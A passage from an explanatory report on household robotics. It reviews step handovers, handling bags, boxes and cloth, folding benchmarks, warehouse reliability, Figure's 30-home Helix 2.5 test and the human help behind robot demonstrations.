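*Don't Drop the BATON* (Xu, Shang and Ferrara, 2026) collects evidence that the problem is widespread. In one study it cites, nine grasping policies each completed the first step about 95% of the time, but their success on the next step ranged from 0% to 78%. In another, the success of four policies fell by 34–67% when earlier steps left the scene in an unfamiliar state, and using thirty times as many demonstrations did not remove the drop.

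Their own system, BATON, gives control to a language model that writes programs for the robot. The programs move the arm through open space using ordinary calculations, and call a learned policy only for steps that involve contact, such as gripping a handle. BATON adds three checks, which Xu and colleagues illustrate with a simulated task in which a robot opens and closes three drawers and puts butter in the empty one:

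- Before the learned policy takes over, the system checks the wrist camera to make sure the handle is between the gripper's fingers.
- Before moving to the next drawer, it turns the wrist back from the angle that the last drawer required.
- When opening the first drawer, it looks ahead in the plan and chooses a grip that will keep the handle within reach for closing.

BATON finds these solutions by practising one step at a time and joining the steps together. If a step takes T attempts on average to succeed for the first time, practising a whole task of K steps can take around T^K attempts, because every step must succeed in the same run. Practising the steps separately takes around KT attempts. With five attempts per step and six steps, separate practice takes around 30 short attempts instead of 15,625 long ones.

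Xu and colleagues tested BATON on RoboMemArena, a set of 26 simulated household tasks that average more than 1,000 movement steps. The system practised each task in one arrangement of objects and then attempted it in ten new ones. It completed 63.5% of whole tasks, compared with 46.1% for the best earlier method and 23.1% for a similar planner that used the same models but practised whole tasks. The gain over the best earlier method is 17.4 percentage points, which the paper's headline gives as a relative improvement of 37.7%. BATON's advantage over the similar planner was largest where objects were out of sight and the robot had to operate drawers and microwaves (50% against 0%), and much smaller where the steps depended less on one another (87.5% against 75%).

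On a real arm, BATON put two objects onto a plate in 19 of 40 trials, compared with 11 for the similar planner and 3 for π0.5. π0.5 tended to follow the same path regardless of how the previous step had ended. BATON still failed more than half the time, although the task is very short by household standards.

Action chunks create a smaller handover problem, because part of the previous movement may still be queued when a step ends. The system in *Let the Mind Conceive, Let the Hand Achieve* (2026) discards the queued movement once it judges a skill complete, and starts the next skill with a new visual history. Its developers measure success separately from the system's judgement that it has finished.

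### One policy or a planner with skills

MEM and HomeBody both have planners, and they differ mainly in how planning connects to movement. MEM's planner is trained as part of the robot policy, whereas HomeBody's is a general model that calls separate skills.

The best argument for a single learned policy is that physical details matter throughout a task. A report that a grasp failed leaves out the gripper's angle and height, which the policy needs to correct the next attempt. MEM keeps recent images, which preserve those details. A learned policy can also scrub a plate or flip a sandwich without an engineer defining a skill for it, and HomeBody's demonstrated library includes neither skill. General models still handle contact poorly without a learned policy. In Xu and colleagues' real-arm test, GPT-5.6 Sol working on its own succeeded in four of 40 trials.

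A separate planner makes more sense when the request is vague or the steps constrain one another. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026) gives the example of getting a living room ready for guests while leaving the children's puzzle on the table. The robot has to decide what counts as ready, where everything belongs and when to stop. A general model used as the planner already contains much of the knowledge this requires. Developers can replace that model with a better one without retraining the skills. They can also read the written plan to find the step that failed.

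The RoboMemArena results suggest that better memory alone would not be enough. The PrediMem policy completed 38.5% of the tasks with its own memory and only 46.1% when researchers gave it a perfect record of what had happened. BATON did better by checking whether the robot was in a position to begin the next step. It still used a learned policy for contact, so its results favour combining a planner with a learned policy rather than replacing one with the other.

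No direct comparison has settled which approach works best. Torne and colleagues compared MEM with other versions of π0.6, and Xu and colleagues did not test MEM. MEM has stronger evidence on long chores in real kitchens, while BATON has clearer evidence on handovers, mostly from simulation. HomeBody's videos show that a planner can carry out a vague request across a room, but without a success rate they don't show that it is more reliable than a learned policy.

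## Handling bags, boxes and cloth

Cups, cans and toy blocks are rigid, and six numbers describe where a rigid object is, three for its position and three for its orientation. Once the robot has a firm grip, the object moves with the gripper, so the robot can calculate where every part of it is. But if the robot holds a towel by one corner, the other three could be in many different places, and some are usually out of sight. Plastic bags have the same problem, and flat cartons have a milder version of it. A sealed box keeps its shape, but it can be too big for one hand and heavy enough to unbalance the robot.

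### Bags

A thin plastic bag is difficult to handle even when empty. Its two sides cling together, so the opening looks like any other edge. To open it, a robot has to pinch one layer without catching the other, then pull the two apart. The film collapses when released, so one arm usually has to hold the bag open while the other fills it.

Physical Intelligence's robot opened a bag of this kind, meant for dog waste, in what the company called the Robot Olympics, a set of events taken from a list of household challenges that Benjie Holson published in September 2025. eWeek's *The Robot Olympics Put Household Chores to the Test* notes that the bag blocks the robot's wrist cameras, so the robot loses its closest view when it needs it. Holson had expected his challenges to take years, but according to Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, the company completed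 11 of the 15 within months. The company's 52% success rate is an average over all its Olympic tasks, so it doesn't show how often the robot succeeded with the bag.

A stiffer bag that stands open is easier. In one test of π0.7, the robot had to put two shirts into a brown grocery bag. Ai and colleagues had collected the training data on a small two-armed robot, whose operators held the bag open with one arm and filled it with the other. They then tested the policy on a single, much larger arm. This robot reached over the bag and placed the shirts inside, a method that was not in the demonstrations, and π0.7 did significantly better than the company's two previous models. But the scoring gave no points for opening the bag, and shirts don't need the careful handling that eggs or bread do.

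The weight of a bag's contents can tear it. Suppose a rubbish bag holds 5 kg, a load of about 49 newtons, and its film is 0.02 mm thick. If the robot pinches a strip 2 cm wide, 20 × 0.02 = 0.4 square millimetres of plastic carries the whole load. The stress is about 120 newtons per square millimetre, and polyethylene film typically fails at a few tens. If the robot instead gathers the whole rim, 1.2 metres around, the load spreads over 60 times as much film and the stress drops to about 2. Real film stretches and spreads some of the load, but a robot that grabs the nearest bit of plastic is still likely to rip it.

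The contents also slump as the bag leaves the floor, so the bag's centre of mass shifts during the lift. Once in the air, the bag swings like a pendulum. If its centre of mass hangs 60 cm below the gripper, each full swing takes 2π√(0.6/9.8) ≈ 1.6 seconds. A robot that stops to open a door has to allow for the bag, which is still moving and may catch on the handle.

### Taking out the rubbish

Taking out the rubbish involves most of these problems. In *Where Autonomy Works*, a report for Epoch AI, Rivière and Denain (2026) defined the task as removing the bag from its bin, closing the bag and taking it to an outdoor bin, without breaking it or spilling anything. In February 2026 they found that two robots had demonstrated parts of the task.

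Tesla's humanoid, Optimus, picked up a rubbish bag, opened the lid of an outdoor bin and dropped the bag in. The task required no walking, and Tesla filmed it in a controlled training warehouse. A wheeled robot from Loki Robotics carried a bag out of a building, using an elevator. It has only one arm and cannot close a bag, and it worked about ten times slower than a person. Loki said its robots had worked eight-hour shifts on campuses and in offices for over six months, although many unusual situations required teleoperation. Neither company had shown a robot removing a bag from an indoor bin or closing the bag.

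π0.7, released two months later, did the first of these. In the test by Ai and colleagues, the robot opened the cabinet under a sink, moved the bin onto the kitchen floor, pulled the bag away from the corners, gathered it and lifted it out. It then set the bag down beside the bin, fitted a new one and put the bin back. The test did not include tying the bag or taking it outside.

| Step | Tesla's Optimus | Loki Robotics | π0.7 |
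|---|---|---|---|
| Free the bag from the bin | No | No | Yes |
| Lift the bag | Yes, from outside a bin | Yes | Yes, after gathering it |
| Close the bag | No | No | No |
| Carry it through the building | No | Yes, including an elevator | No |
| Drop it in an outdoor bin | Yes, after opening the lid | Took it out of the building | No |
| Fit a new bag | Not reported | Not reported | Yes |

None of the three robots closed the bag. To tie a knot, a robot has to keep the neck bunched, make a loop and pass a slippery end through it, which is very hard with one hand. A drawstring bag would be easier to close.

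Together, the demonstrations in the table don't show that a robot can do the whole chore, because each began with the bag in a state that suited that demonstration. The π0.7 test ends with an open bag on the floor. A second robot would have to close the bag and pick it up without tipping it over and spilling the contents, which is another case of the handover problem.

π0.7's result on the rubbish task is a progress score out of 12, with three points each for getting the bin out, removing the old bag, fitting the new one and putting the bin back. A robot that never managed to open the new bag could still score ten points, or 83%, and leave the bin without a liner. π0.7 came close to the score of a π0.6 model fine-tuned for the job. Replacing rubbish bags was already in π0.7's training data, so this was a test of skill at a familiar task.

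Broderick (2026), in *A startup in California is renting out humanoid robots*, reports that by September Tau Robotics was charging $30 an hour for robots that can vacuum, wipe kitchen counters and take out the trash. An August CBS News article on the same company, *Are humanoid robots ready to scrub your kitchen*, concludes "not quite" and cites experts who expect wider adoption to take years. Tau's list of services does not show whether the robot ties the bag, how often it spills something or how much a person helps.

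### Carrying a closed box

A large carton often has no handle, so a robot has to squeeze it between two hands and rely on friction. To keep the box from slipping, each hand must press with a force of at least N = mg/(2μ), where m is the mass of the box, g is the acceleration due to gravity and μ is the coefficient of friction between hand and cardboard. For a 10 kg box and μ = 0.4, that is about 123 newtons per hand, roughly the weight of 12.5 kg. If the robot presses much too hard, the walls buckle. The arms also have to move together, because a small change in the distance between them can loosen the grip or crush the box.

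The load changes the robot's balance too. If a 35 kg humanoid holds a 5 kg box with its centre 40 cm in front of the robot's own centre of mass, their combined centre of mass is 5 × 0.4 / 40 = 0.05 metres further forward. The robot has to lean back to offset this before its weight passes its toes. The box also hides the floor and the robot's feet, and the wrist cameras may show only cardboard.

In *RoboHome* (November 2026), Zhang, Wang and colleagues tested box carrying in simulation. A Unitree G1 had to pick up a box from a hallway floor, carry it through a doorway into a bedroom and put it on a low table. The researchers fine-tuned three policies on 50 demonstrations of each task and gave each policy 20 trials. Nvidia's GR00T N1.7 succeeded in 35% of trials, compared with 20% for π0.5 and 5% for the older ACT.

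The same policies reached 75%, 45% and 10% on a task called "trash disposal". The robot only had to pick up a bottle and drop it into a bin, much as Huh and colleagues' robot did with old cartons. The 75% therefore does not measure how well the policies handle rubbish bags.

The simulated robot was physically capable of carrying the box most of the time, since the program that produced the demonstrations passed all the checks in 86% of box-carrying runs and 100% of bottle runs. That program, written by a coding model, could read the exact position of every object from the simulator. If a hand missed its target, it could also rewind the simulation and correct the movement. The policy works from camera images and can do neither, and it had only 50 demonstrations to learn from. More demonstrations might raise the 35%, which Zhang and colleagues treat as preliminary.

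The box was probably not the only reason for the low score. GR00T also succeeded only 35% of the time at putting a bottle in a fridge and 40% of the time at storing an item in a drawer, even though both tasks involve small, rigid objects. Like box carrying, these tasks have more stages than dropping a bottle into a bin.

### Flat cartons and cloth

A flat carton has stiff panels that turn on creases, and the robot has to fold them in the right order. On an ordinary shipping box, the short bottom flaps go in before the long ones. Creased cardboard springs back, so one arm often has to hold a fold in place while the other makes the next. The robot can't restore a crushed panel, though a fold in the wrong place can usually be undone.

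Cloth has no creases to guide a fold. A robot can pull it but can hardly push it, because it buckles. A towel in a heap may show no corners, and a fold can look just like a hem. A common method is to pick the towel up anywhere and let it hang. The point of a rectangle farthest from the grip is always a corner, so the lowest point is usually a corner, which the other arm can grasp. This rule does not work for a shirt, because it has sleeves and a collar.

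As recently as December 2026, *Robots are finally folding towels* (DeGeurin, 2026) described folding a single towel as one of the trickiest tasks for robots yet. Much of the difficulty is in spreading out a heaped cloth, so folding success rates depend heavily on whether the laundry starts in a basket or already spread out on a table.

### Results for folding

Ai and colleagues tested π0.7 on cartons and clothes. In the first test, the robot had to build a box from a flat carton without seriously damaging it. In two others, it took an item from a laundry basket, folded it and stacked it. One of these laundry tests used T-shirts and shorts, and the other used a button-up shirt, the hardest item in a more varied set of clothes.

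The general model, π0.7, had success rates similar to those of specialist policies that Physical Intelligence had trained separately for each job with *reinforcement learning*, in which a policy improves by trial and error. It also had higher *throughput*, meaning more successes per hour, on the boxes and the button-up shirt. Rivière and Denain put the company's earlier success rates at 95% for T-shirts and shorts and 75% for harder items such as jeans. Those earlier robots took about five times as long as a person to fold a towel and at least ten times as long for jeans.

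A single model that can match several specialists is useful, but π0.7 learned these jobs partly from recordings of the specialists practising, which Ai and colleagues included in its training data. When the team left out all recordings from policy evaluations, the model did worse on all of these tasks, especially in throughput. A company that wanted the same results on a new kind of box might still have to train a specialist first.

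The 80% success rate on a pair of heavy industrial arms came from an easier starting point, with the shirt already flat on the table. But success required three aligned folds and full marks for neatness. π0.7 also adapted its grip to the heavy arms. On the smaller robot used for training, operators often tilted the gripper to pin the fabric against the table before lifting it. On the heavy arms, π0.7 brought the gripper straight down, which suited their size and position. π0.7 did better when a second model supplied pictures of how the scene should look at the end of each step, which can show the right shape for a half-folded shirt more directly than words.

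*HoloBrain-0 Technical Report* (Lin, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives success rates for a wider range of objects. The team at Horizon Robotics tested its own model and two from Physical Intelligence on two arms fixed to a table. Each task had about 20 trials, with objects in the same set of starting positions for every model. For HoloBrain-0, the results table shows the larger version.

| Task | HoloBrain-0 | π0.5 | π0 |
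|---|---|---|---|
| Fold a paper box | 95% | 65% | 80% |
| Fold a towel twice | 84% | 63% | 32% |
| Fold a T-shirt four times | 75% | 50% | 15% |
| Clear a table of varied objects into a basket | 95% | 98% | 88% |

In the last task, the robot could try up to three times to pick up each object. The team's collection included soft and partly transparent items, and half the objects in the test were new to the policy. All three models did well. Soft objects are easier to handle when their final shape doesn't matter, and the T-shirt was much harder because the robot had to leave it in a particular shape.

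The T-shirt test began at the third of eight stages, so the 75% success rate leaves out any failures in the first two. If each of those stages succeeded 95% of the time, the success rate for the whole job would be 0.75 × 0.95² ≈ 68%. HoloBrain-0's lead over π0.5 on this task is about five shirts in 20, which could be luck. The result for the paper box is stronger, with about 19 successes against 13.

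The HoloBrain-0 team used about 30 hours of data for each of the two longer folding tasks. For the T-shirt, Lin and colleagues first recorded around 200 complete demonstrations and then concentrated on single steps. They grouped the policy's failures by cause, recreated the failed states with small variations, and recorded corrections of two or three seconds that returned the cloth to a good state. Like DAgger, this method adds training data where the policy goes wrong, but it addresses a group of similar failures at once. This is particularly useful for cloth because a sleeve can be misplaced in many slightly different ways.

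### What touch sensing adds

Robots can fold boxes and shirts fairly well without touch sensors. Neither π0.7 nor HoloBrain-0 uses them. π0.7 works from camera images and the robot's joint positions, and HoloBrain-0 adds depth images.

Cameras are least useful at the moment of contact, when the gripper blocks their view of the contact point. A touch sensor in the fingertip can measure how hard the finger is pressing, so the robot can hold a carton tightly without crushing it. The sensor can also detect the tiny sideways movements that begin a slip, before a camera would show the object moving. That could give the robot time to tighten its hold on a swinging bag.

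Touch could also help a robot separate layers. The gap between a gripper's jaws roughly indicates an object's thickness, but two layers of the plastic film described above are only 0.02 mm thicker than one. A person rubs the film between finger and thumb until the layers slide apart. A robot with sensitive fingertips could try the same, and the fingertip sensors on Figure's latest humanoid might be sensitive enough.

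It is unclear how much touch sensing would improve success rates at household tasks. Rivière and Denain report that Physical Intelligence's robot inserted and turned a key, a task that Holson considered extremely hard without force sensing. Good vision and enough practice can evidently replace touch in some tasks. Researchers could measure the benefit for bags by training the same policy with and without touch readings and comparing the two on the same bags.

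### Why warehouse robots are more reliable

Robots already handle boxes and soft packages in commercial warehouses. Amazon's Vulcan is a fixed arm that picks items from storage pods and stows them in compartments. It can handle books, bottles and a bag of Skittles at close to human speed. Boston Dynamics' Stretch unloads heavy cardboard boxes from containers onto a conveyor belt, apparently faster than people do. Rivière and Denain estimate that such robots are over 99% reliable, and possibly 99.9%. Their estimate comes from interviews with roboticists, so it is less certain than a published count of successes and failures would be.

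Figure's one-hour parcel demonstration is closer to the household robots because it used a humanoid and a learned policy. In an uncut video, the robot moved cardboard boxes and plastic mailers between conveyor belts and turned them so a scanner could read their barcodes. It handled the boxes quickly and roughly, but moved the mailers more gently and spread them flat. Figure claimed 95% accuracy. The robot was about four times slower than an average worker, and Figure did not test other types or sizes of package.

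The robot's job was much easier than taking out the rubbish, even though a plastic mailer is as floppy as many household bags. The mailer was already sealed, and it could land in almost any shape as long as its barcode was readable. A bad grasp also affected only one parcel, whereas a robot that tears a rubbish bag in a kitchen has to clean up the spilled rubbish before it can continue, which is harder than carrying the bag.

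A warehouse operator can also arrange the surroundings to suit the robot. The belt stays at the same height, the lighting can stay constant, and Vulcan's storage pods have a known layout. If a robot works with only one kind of shelf, the operator can install that shelf everywhere. A household robot has to handle whatever bin, bags and furniture the owner has, and the owner may change any of them without warning.

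Warehouse employees do some of the work that the robots cannot. Vulcan calls for a person when it cannot handle an item, and an employee has to bring Stretch to the right place before it can unload. At 99% reliability, a robot that moves 1,000 boxes will fail about ten times, which is manageable if somebody is nearby to help. In a home, that person would often be the owner. Vulcan also works in an area that people do not enter, so, unlike a home robot, it does not have to avoid children or dogs.

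Commercial order packing also relies on people. Physical Intelligence quotes a partner company whose robots pack orders at customers' sites. The partner reports better success rates and shorter cycle times with π0.6 than with π0.5, but still has a remote team that steps in when needed. Groceries would be harder to pack than many orders because the robot has to put heavy items at the bottom and avoid squeezing soft ones.

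Robots can manage soft objects when the objects vary little. The battery maker CATL claims 99% reliability for humanoids that plug connectors on flexible cables into battery packs, and DYNA Robotics reports a similar rate for folding towels for commercial clients. In both cases, the robots handle much the same object each time. A home laundry basket is more varied and might contain a fitted sheet, a child's sock and a shirt with one sleeve inside out.

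Engineers can also remove a difficult step by redesigning the equipment. tech360.tv describes a large bin from HTX Studio in China that empties smaller robotic bins. A clamp lifts the full bag out of the small bin, and heated wires seal it and cut it off. The full bag drops into the large bin, and the machine installs a new bag. This avoids tying the bag, but it depends on small bins built to fit the machine. The small bins reach the machine by following strips of light on the studio floor.

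## Working in unfamiliar homes

Homes differ, so a household robot that needed training data from each one could not work in a new home until someone had collected data there. Physical Intelligence argued in *π0.5* (2025) that the biggest challenge in robotics is *generalization*, or transfer to new settings and objects, rather than agility or dexterity. Adcock calls generalization the "holy grail for robotics".

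### What can be new

An unfamiliar home differs from the training homes in several ways at once, and each difference requires something else of the robot. The table illustrates this with loading a dishwasher.

| What is new | Example | What the robot has to change |
|---|---|---|
| Room layout | The dishwasher is in a tight corner | Where it stands and how it reaches |
| Object of a known kind | A wide pasta bowl | Its grip, and how much room it leaves in the rack |
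| State of a familiar object | The rack is nearly full | Which slot it uses, and whether it moves other dishes first |
| Appliance | The door opens when pushed, and cutlery goes in a top tray | How it operates the machine |
| Task | The filter needs cleaning | The goal and every step |

A robot can handle one kind of unfamiliarity well and fail at another. To pick up an unfamiliar bowl, it can rely on its training with hundreds of similar bowls. That training doesn't help it find space in a crowded rack. A rack with 20 slots, each full or empty, has over a million possible arrangements, so a robot can encounter a new one even in a kitchen where it has worked for months. A camera image of a new appliance may not show which way the door opens, so the robot has to try one side and remember the result, as in the fridge test of MEM.

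Earlier results show how much robots' ability to handle new objects can differ from their ability to cope with changed surroundings. Lin and colleagues' robot arms coped well with new objects on a table, whereas Kress-Gazit and colleagues' shirt-folding policy stopped working after they reorganised the lab. These were different robots with different training, so the comparison is loose, but neither result would have helped predict the other.

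### Training in about 100 homes

One way to prepare a robot for an unfamiliar home is to train it in many others. For π0.5, Physical Intelligence collected data with mobile robots in about 100 homes. However, 97.6% of the examples in the first training phase came from other sources, including other kinds of robots, laboratory recordings, and web data such as captioned images and questions about pictures. The resulting policy could hang up towels, make beds and clean kitchens in homes that were not in its training data.

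The company also trained versions of the model on data from different numbers of homes and compared them in places new to all of them. Performance generally rose with the number of homes, and at about 100 homes it came close to that of a version trained on data from the test homes.

That last comparison helps separate the difficulty of an unfamiliar home from the difficulty of the chore. If a policy does about as well in an unfamiliar home as one trained there, the unfamiliarity hardly affects its performance, and most of its remaining failures must have other causes. But the curve shows average progress, not the share of runs in which the robot finished the whole job. It also covers only a few kinds of chore, such as putting dishes in a sink and clothes in a basket. A hundred homes may provide enough variety for those chores but far too little for operating unfamiliar appliances.

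Later systems have attempted harder work in new places. MEM followed recipes in unfamiliar kitchens, and π0.7 can follow instructions for jobs that involve several stages and various kitchen appliances. Huh and colleagues took a different approach with HomeBody, which had no training data from its test kitchen but explored the room before starting work.

### Figure's 30-home test

None of these projects tested whole chores in as many homes as Figure did in September 2026. Figure had trained its previous model, Helix 02, on data from the places where the robot would work. According to *Figure AI 宣称找到了机器人版 scaling law，同行却说它其实根本不会泛化* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 极客公园, a common complaint was that every demonstration took place in a well-lit showroom. Figure therefore rented 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area and sent in robots running a new model, Helix 2.5. It published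 the results on 17 September as "Helix 2.5: Zero-Shot 30-Home Generalization".

The robots' three chores were tidying toys in a living room, folding towels and making a bed. 박정환's *Helix 2.5, 처음 보는 30개 집에서 집안일을 수행한 휴머노이드 모델* (2026), a post on a Korean developers' forum, reproduces Figure's rules and counts.

| Chore | Required for success | Time limit | Helix 2.5 | Same model without pretraining |
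|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tidy toys | All 13 to 15 toys in the basket | 1 minute per toy | 56 of 140 (40%) | 7 of 140 (5%) |
| Fold towels | All four towels folded and in the basket | 3 minutes per towel | 87 of 140 (62%) | 12 of 140 (9%) |
| Make the bed | Both pillows and both upper corners of the duvet at the head of the bed, duvet spread flat | 1 minute per pillow and per side of the duvet | 94 of 140 (67%) | 16 of 140 (11%) |
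| All three | | | 237 of 420 (56%) | 35 of 420 (8%) |

Figure's text gives 9% for the model without pretraining, but 35 successes in 420 trials is 8.3%.

Before each run, staff scattered the toys over the floor, sofa and tables, dropped the towels without arranging them, or messed up the bed. They followed the same setup rules for both models but did not return objects to fixed positions. The robot used each home's own sofa, bed and folding surface. Figure obtained the toys, towels and bedding beforehand, and an AI model and then a human reviewer checked that none of these items appeared in the training data for the chores. 爱范儿 reports that the evaluation was blind, which presumably means the scorers did not know which model they were watching.

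The scoring was strict. A folded towel left outside the basket counted as a failure, and so did any run with a safety intervention.

Tidying has the lowest success rate, but it also gives the robot the most chances to fail. If success with each object is independent of the others, a 40% success rate for runs with 14 toys corresponds to 0.40^(1/14) ≈ 94% per toy, and 62% for runs with four towels corresponds to 0.62^(1/4) ≈ 89% per towel. A single towel was therefore probably harder than a single toy, as expected for a deformable object. To complete 95% of its tidying runs, the robot would have to cut its failure rate per toy from about 6% to 0.4%.

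极客公园 also reports that the robots succeeded at least once in every home. This is weak evidence of reliability, because Figure ran an average of 14 trials per home, and a robot that succeeded in only 20% of trials would still succeed at least once in about 29 of the 30 homes. A customer would want to know whether the robot works in 56% of attempts in every home, or nearly always in some homes and rarely in others.

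智东西's *Figure新模型来了，零样本走进30个陌生家庭干家务，验证人机转换Scaling Law* (2026) describes a tidying run of about a minute and a half from the four hours of footage. The robot missed its last object, tried again from another angle and succeeded. A person handed it the basket, so in an empty home it would have had to find one itself. In another run, it folded four towels almost without error but took more than five minutes. 腾讯科技 reports that the robots sometimes stepped back to get a better position, or walked around the bed to finish from the other side.

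### What "zero-shot" covered

The robots had been trained for these chores, and only the homes and objects were new. Figure had fine-tuned a separate policy for each chore from the same pretrained model, using data from other places. It kept each policy fixed across all 30 homes and did not use the trial results to choose which version to test. When Adcock wrote that the robots were working "without any new training", he meant that they had no additional training for these homes.

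The robot also did not have to decide which chore to do next. If someone had switched policies between chores and the results were independent, the robot would have completed all three in a row about 17% of the time (0.40 × 0.62 × 0.67).

The three chores also appeared in Index, the collection of videos of people used for pretraining. Figure says that no single chore made up more than 1.90% of it. Index contained over 16 million clips when Figure launched it publicly in August, according to 智东西's *Figure正式发布Index* (2026). If the 1.90% refers to clips and the training set was about that size, Helix 2.5 could have learned from up to 300,000 clips of a single chore.

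Of the novelties in the table, Figure tested new layouts and new objects of known kinds together. It also partly tested new states, since the toys and towels started in uncontrolled positions. But a crumpled towel always has to end up folded, whereas a nearly full dishwasher may require a different plan. None of the three chores involved an appliance, and the robot had been trained on all three. Any claim of general-purpose ability would have to meet the harder requirement of doing chores the robot was not trained on.

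The homes may also have been easier than most. All were in one region of California, and Figure had rented them for the test. The 极客公园 writer thought they still looked like 30 well-lit showrooms. Homes where people live are likely to have more things on the floor, and a child might take toys back out of the basket.

### What the comparison with 9% measures

Figure's comparison was well controlled. Both models had the same architecture, training settings, task data and evaluation, but one started from random weights and the other from the model pretrained on Index. The pretrained model succeeded 202 more times in the same number of trials, which is far too large a difference to be due to chance.

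However, a model that starts from random numbers is a weak baseline, because it has to learn what a towel or a sofa looks like from the task data alone. A policy built on a vision-language model, as Helix 02 was, might have done much better than 9% in the same homes. The experiment therefore shows that pretraining on Index is much better than no pretraining, but not that video of people is better than web data or recordings from other robots.

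Figure also compares Helix 2.5 with Helix 02. According to 腾讯科技, a Helix 02 policy for the same kind of task had trained on data from the place where Figure tested it. Helix 2.5 reached a comparable success rate in the 30 unfamiliar homes with half as much task data. Figure summarises this as halving what it takes to teach a behaviour while making it work in 30 times as many places.

If Helix 02 did no better despite being trained on site, unfamiliar surroundings may not be the main reason that Helix 2.5 failed 44% of its trials. The chores may be hard for this robot anywhere. But the two models also differ in their pretraining, so a better test would be to fine-tune Helix 2.5 on data from one of the 30 homes and measure how much it improves there. Physical Intelligence made that kind of comparison with π0.5. Figure could also vary one thing at a time, for example by testing new towels in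 a familiar room and then familiar towels in a new one.

Two of Figure's critics focused on the 183 failures. One of them, Tony Zhao, who runs the competing home-robot company Sunday Robotics, wrote that useful work requires both generalization and reliability. His company had reported that its ACT-2 model folded clothes successfully in 778 of 785 attempts (99.1%). 极客公园 points out that the figures are not directly comparable, because each of Sunday's attempts involved one garment and each of Figure's involved four towels. At 99.1% per garment, a robot would fold four in a row about 96% of the time, so the difference in counting explains only part of the gap. The two companies also used different robots and objects, and a test of reliability in one setting can't show how a robot would do in 30 others.

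Nikolai Ensslen, a co-founder of the motion-control company Synapticon, praised Figure for publishing its success rate but took the number as proof that imitation learning does not generalize. By his definition, a system generalizes only if it works every time in a new place. This definition combines reliability with transfer to new places, which are better kept separate. A robot that folds towels successfully 60% of the time both in its own lab and in a stranger's home has transferred its skill, even though it is unreliable in both places. The failures are just as bad for the owner whatever their cause, and Zhao's objection still stands.

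极客公园 connects the dispute to the arrival of GPT-6. Some roboticists now expect a general model to handle an unfamiliar situation by trying something, observing the result and revising its plan, as HomeBody's planner can. They doubt that a policy trained to imitate will recover well from situations outside its training data, however large that data becomes.

### Whether more human video will close the gap

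Figure's response to the failures is to collect more video. *Project Go-Big* had set out this strategy earlier and announced a partnership with Brookfield, which owns more than 100,000 residential units. In that project, Figure trained Helix on first-person video of people, without robot data, and the robots learned to navigate cluttered rooms. Navigation is a good candidate for this kind of learning because the robot can follow much the same route as the person, whereas handling a towel depends more on the details of the hand.

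Index has since greatly expanded the collection. People record themselves doing chores or their ordinary work, and Figure pays them through an app. By late August, the app had about 44,000 weekly users and Figure had collected data in 108 countries and regions. In September, the company said Index was gathering about 35 minutes of video every second, or roughly 50,000 hours a day. No company could collect teleoperated robot data nearly that fast. Figure has also committed $3.5 billion to computing power for training Helix.

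Figure bases its confidence partly on a *scaling curve*, a measurement of how a model changes as its training data grows. It trained four models on one, two, four and eight units of Index data, keeping model size and later training the same. Each larger dataset contained the smaller ones. Figure measured each model's *loss*, the error in its prediction of the robot's next movement. The loss fell smoothly with each doubling of the data. Figure used the results from the first three models to predict the fourth model's loss to within 0.54% of the total change across the experiment.

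This is good evidence that more human video improves the prediction of robot movements, at least over three doublings. Figure can also use the curve to estimate the benefit of a larger training run before paying for it. But the curve does not show how often the robot completes a chore. Figure has published success rates only with and without Index pretraining, and two points are not enough to tell whether the success rate is still climbing or leveling off.

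Average loss can fall without any improvement where it matters most. Suppose 99% of moments in a chore are routine, with an average loss of 1, and the other 1% are difficult, with an average loss of 5. The overall average is 1.04. If more data halves the loss in the routine moments but not in the difficult ones, the overall average falls by 48%, to about 0.55. The robot would move more accurately through the air but still drop a towel at the same point as before.

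The loss may also be lowest in situations that don't test whether the robot can recover from mistakes. If Figure measured it on recordings of successful work, then, like Ross and Bagnell's error rate, it leaves out what the robot does after a mistake such as pushing a pillow behind the bed.

How much data the last few per cent would require depends on how much each doubling of the data reduces failures, which Figure has not measured publicly. The smooth loss curve is compatible with each doubling halving the failures or removing only a fifth of them. If each doubling halved them, Figure could cut failures from 44% to 1% with about 44 times as much data, which might be achievable at the rate Index is growing. If each removed only a fifth, the company would need about 17 doublings, or more than 100,000 times as much data.

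Videos of people may do little to help robots with some failures. A person's fingers lose their grip somewhat differently from a robot's, and a head-mounted camera does not record how hard the hand is pressing. People also seldom make the mistakes that robots make, so even millions of clips may contain few examples of how to correct them. However, Figure credits Index pretraining for the robots' ability to step back and try again, and a person's habit of moving around a bed could plausibly transfer. Learning to handle slips specific to the robot's hands probably requires data from the robot.

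Physical Intelligence has found that robot data also affects how much a model can learn from human video. Without broad pretraining, its model represented human video and robot recordings separately. As the company added more varied robot data from other tasks, the two sets of representations began to overlap, and the model performed better on tests of generalization. This suggests that human video is most useful as an addition to diverse robot data. Helix 2.5 shows that another order can work, since it was pretrained on Index alone and trained on task data afterwards. The two companies used different robots and training methods, so neither result settles how much robot data a home robot needs.

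*RDT2* describes a general robot model trained on over 10,000 hours of demonstrations that people recorded with a hand-held device. The model is meant to transfer household skills to new homes, objects and robot arms without further training. A device like this can record movements in a form closer to a robot gripper's than ordinary video does, which leaves less for the model to infer. But people have to carry the device and use it in place of their bare hands, so it is harder to collect data on the scale of Index.

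Figure could test its argument fairly directly with the four models it already has from the scaling experiment. It could fine-tune each one for the three chores and run them all in the same unfamiliar homes. At 420 trials per model, this would take 1,680 trials and show how the number of completed chores changes across the four models.

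## The human help behind robots in homes

In Figure's 30-home test, people prepared each room and handed over the basket, but the robots did the chores. The robots that customers can order in late 2026 depend far more on people, and in some cases a person controls every movement.

### Six kinds of help

The table lists the main kinds of human help, roughly from most to least visible to someone who could watch the whole production, including the operator's desk.

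| Kind of help | What the person does | What a video can still show |
|---|---|---|
| Full remote control | Controls the robot throughout | The robot's body can do the chore |
| Takeover at difficult moments | Controls the robot for seconds or minutes | The policy can do the steps between takeovers |
| Spoken coaching | Tells the robot what to do next | The policy can carry out the steps, but perhaps not plan them |
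| Resetting the scene | Puts back what the robot dropped or moved | The policy can work from a good starting point, but perhaps not recover from a bad one |
| Arranging objects beforehand | Clears the floor, opens the dishwasher, turns handles outwards | The policy can do the chore from that arrangement |
| Choosing the best take | Films many attempts and publishes one | The robot succeeded at least once |

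Full teleoperation helps show what a robot's hardware can do. If a skilled operator can load a dishwasher through the robot's cameras and arms, a policy that fails at the same job probably fails because of software. An operator's failure is weaker evidence that the hardware is at fault, because operators make mistakes too. In the π0.7 comparison, the experts who folded shirts with unfamiliar industrial arms failed about a fifth of the time.

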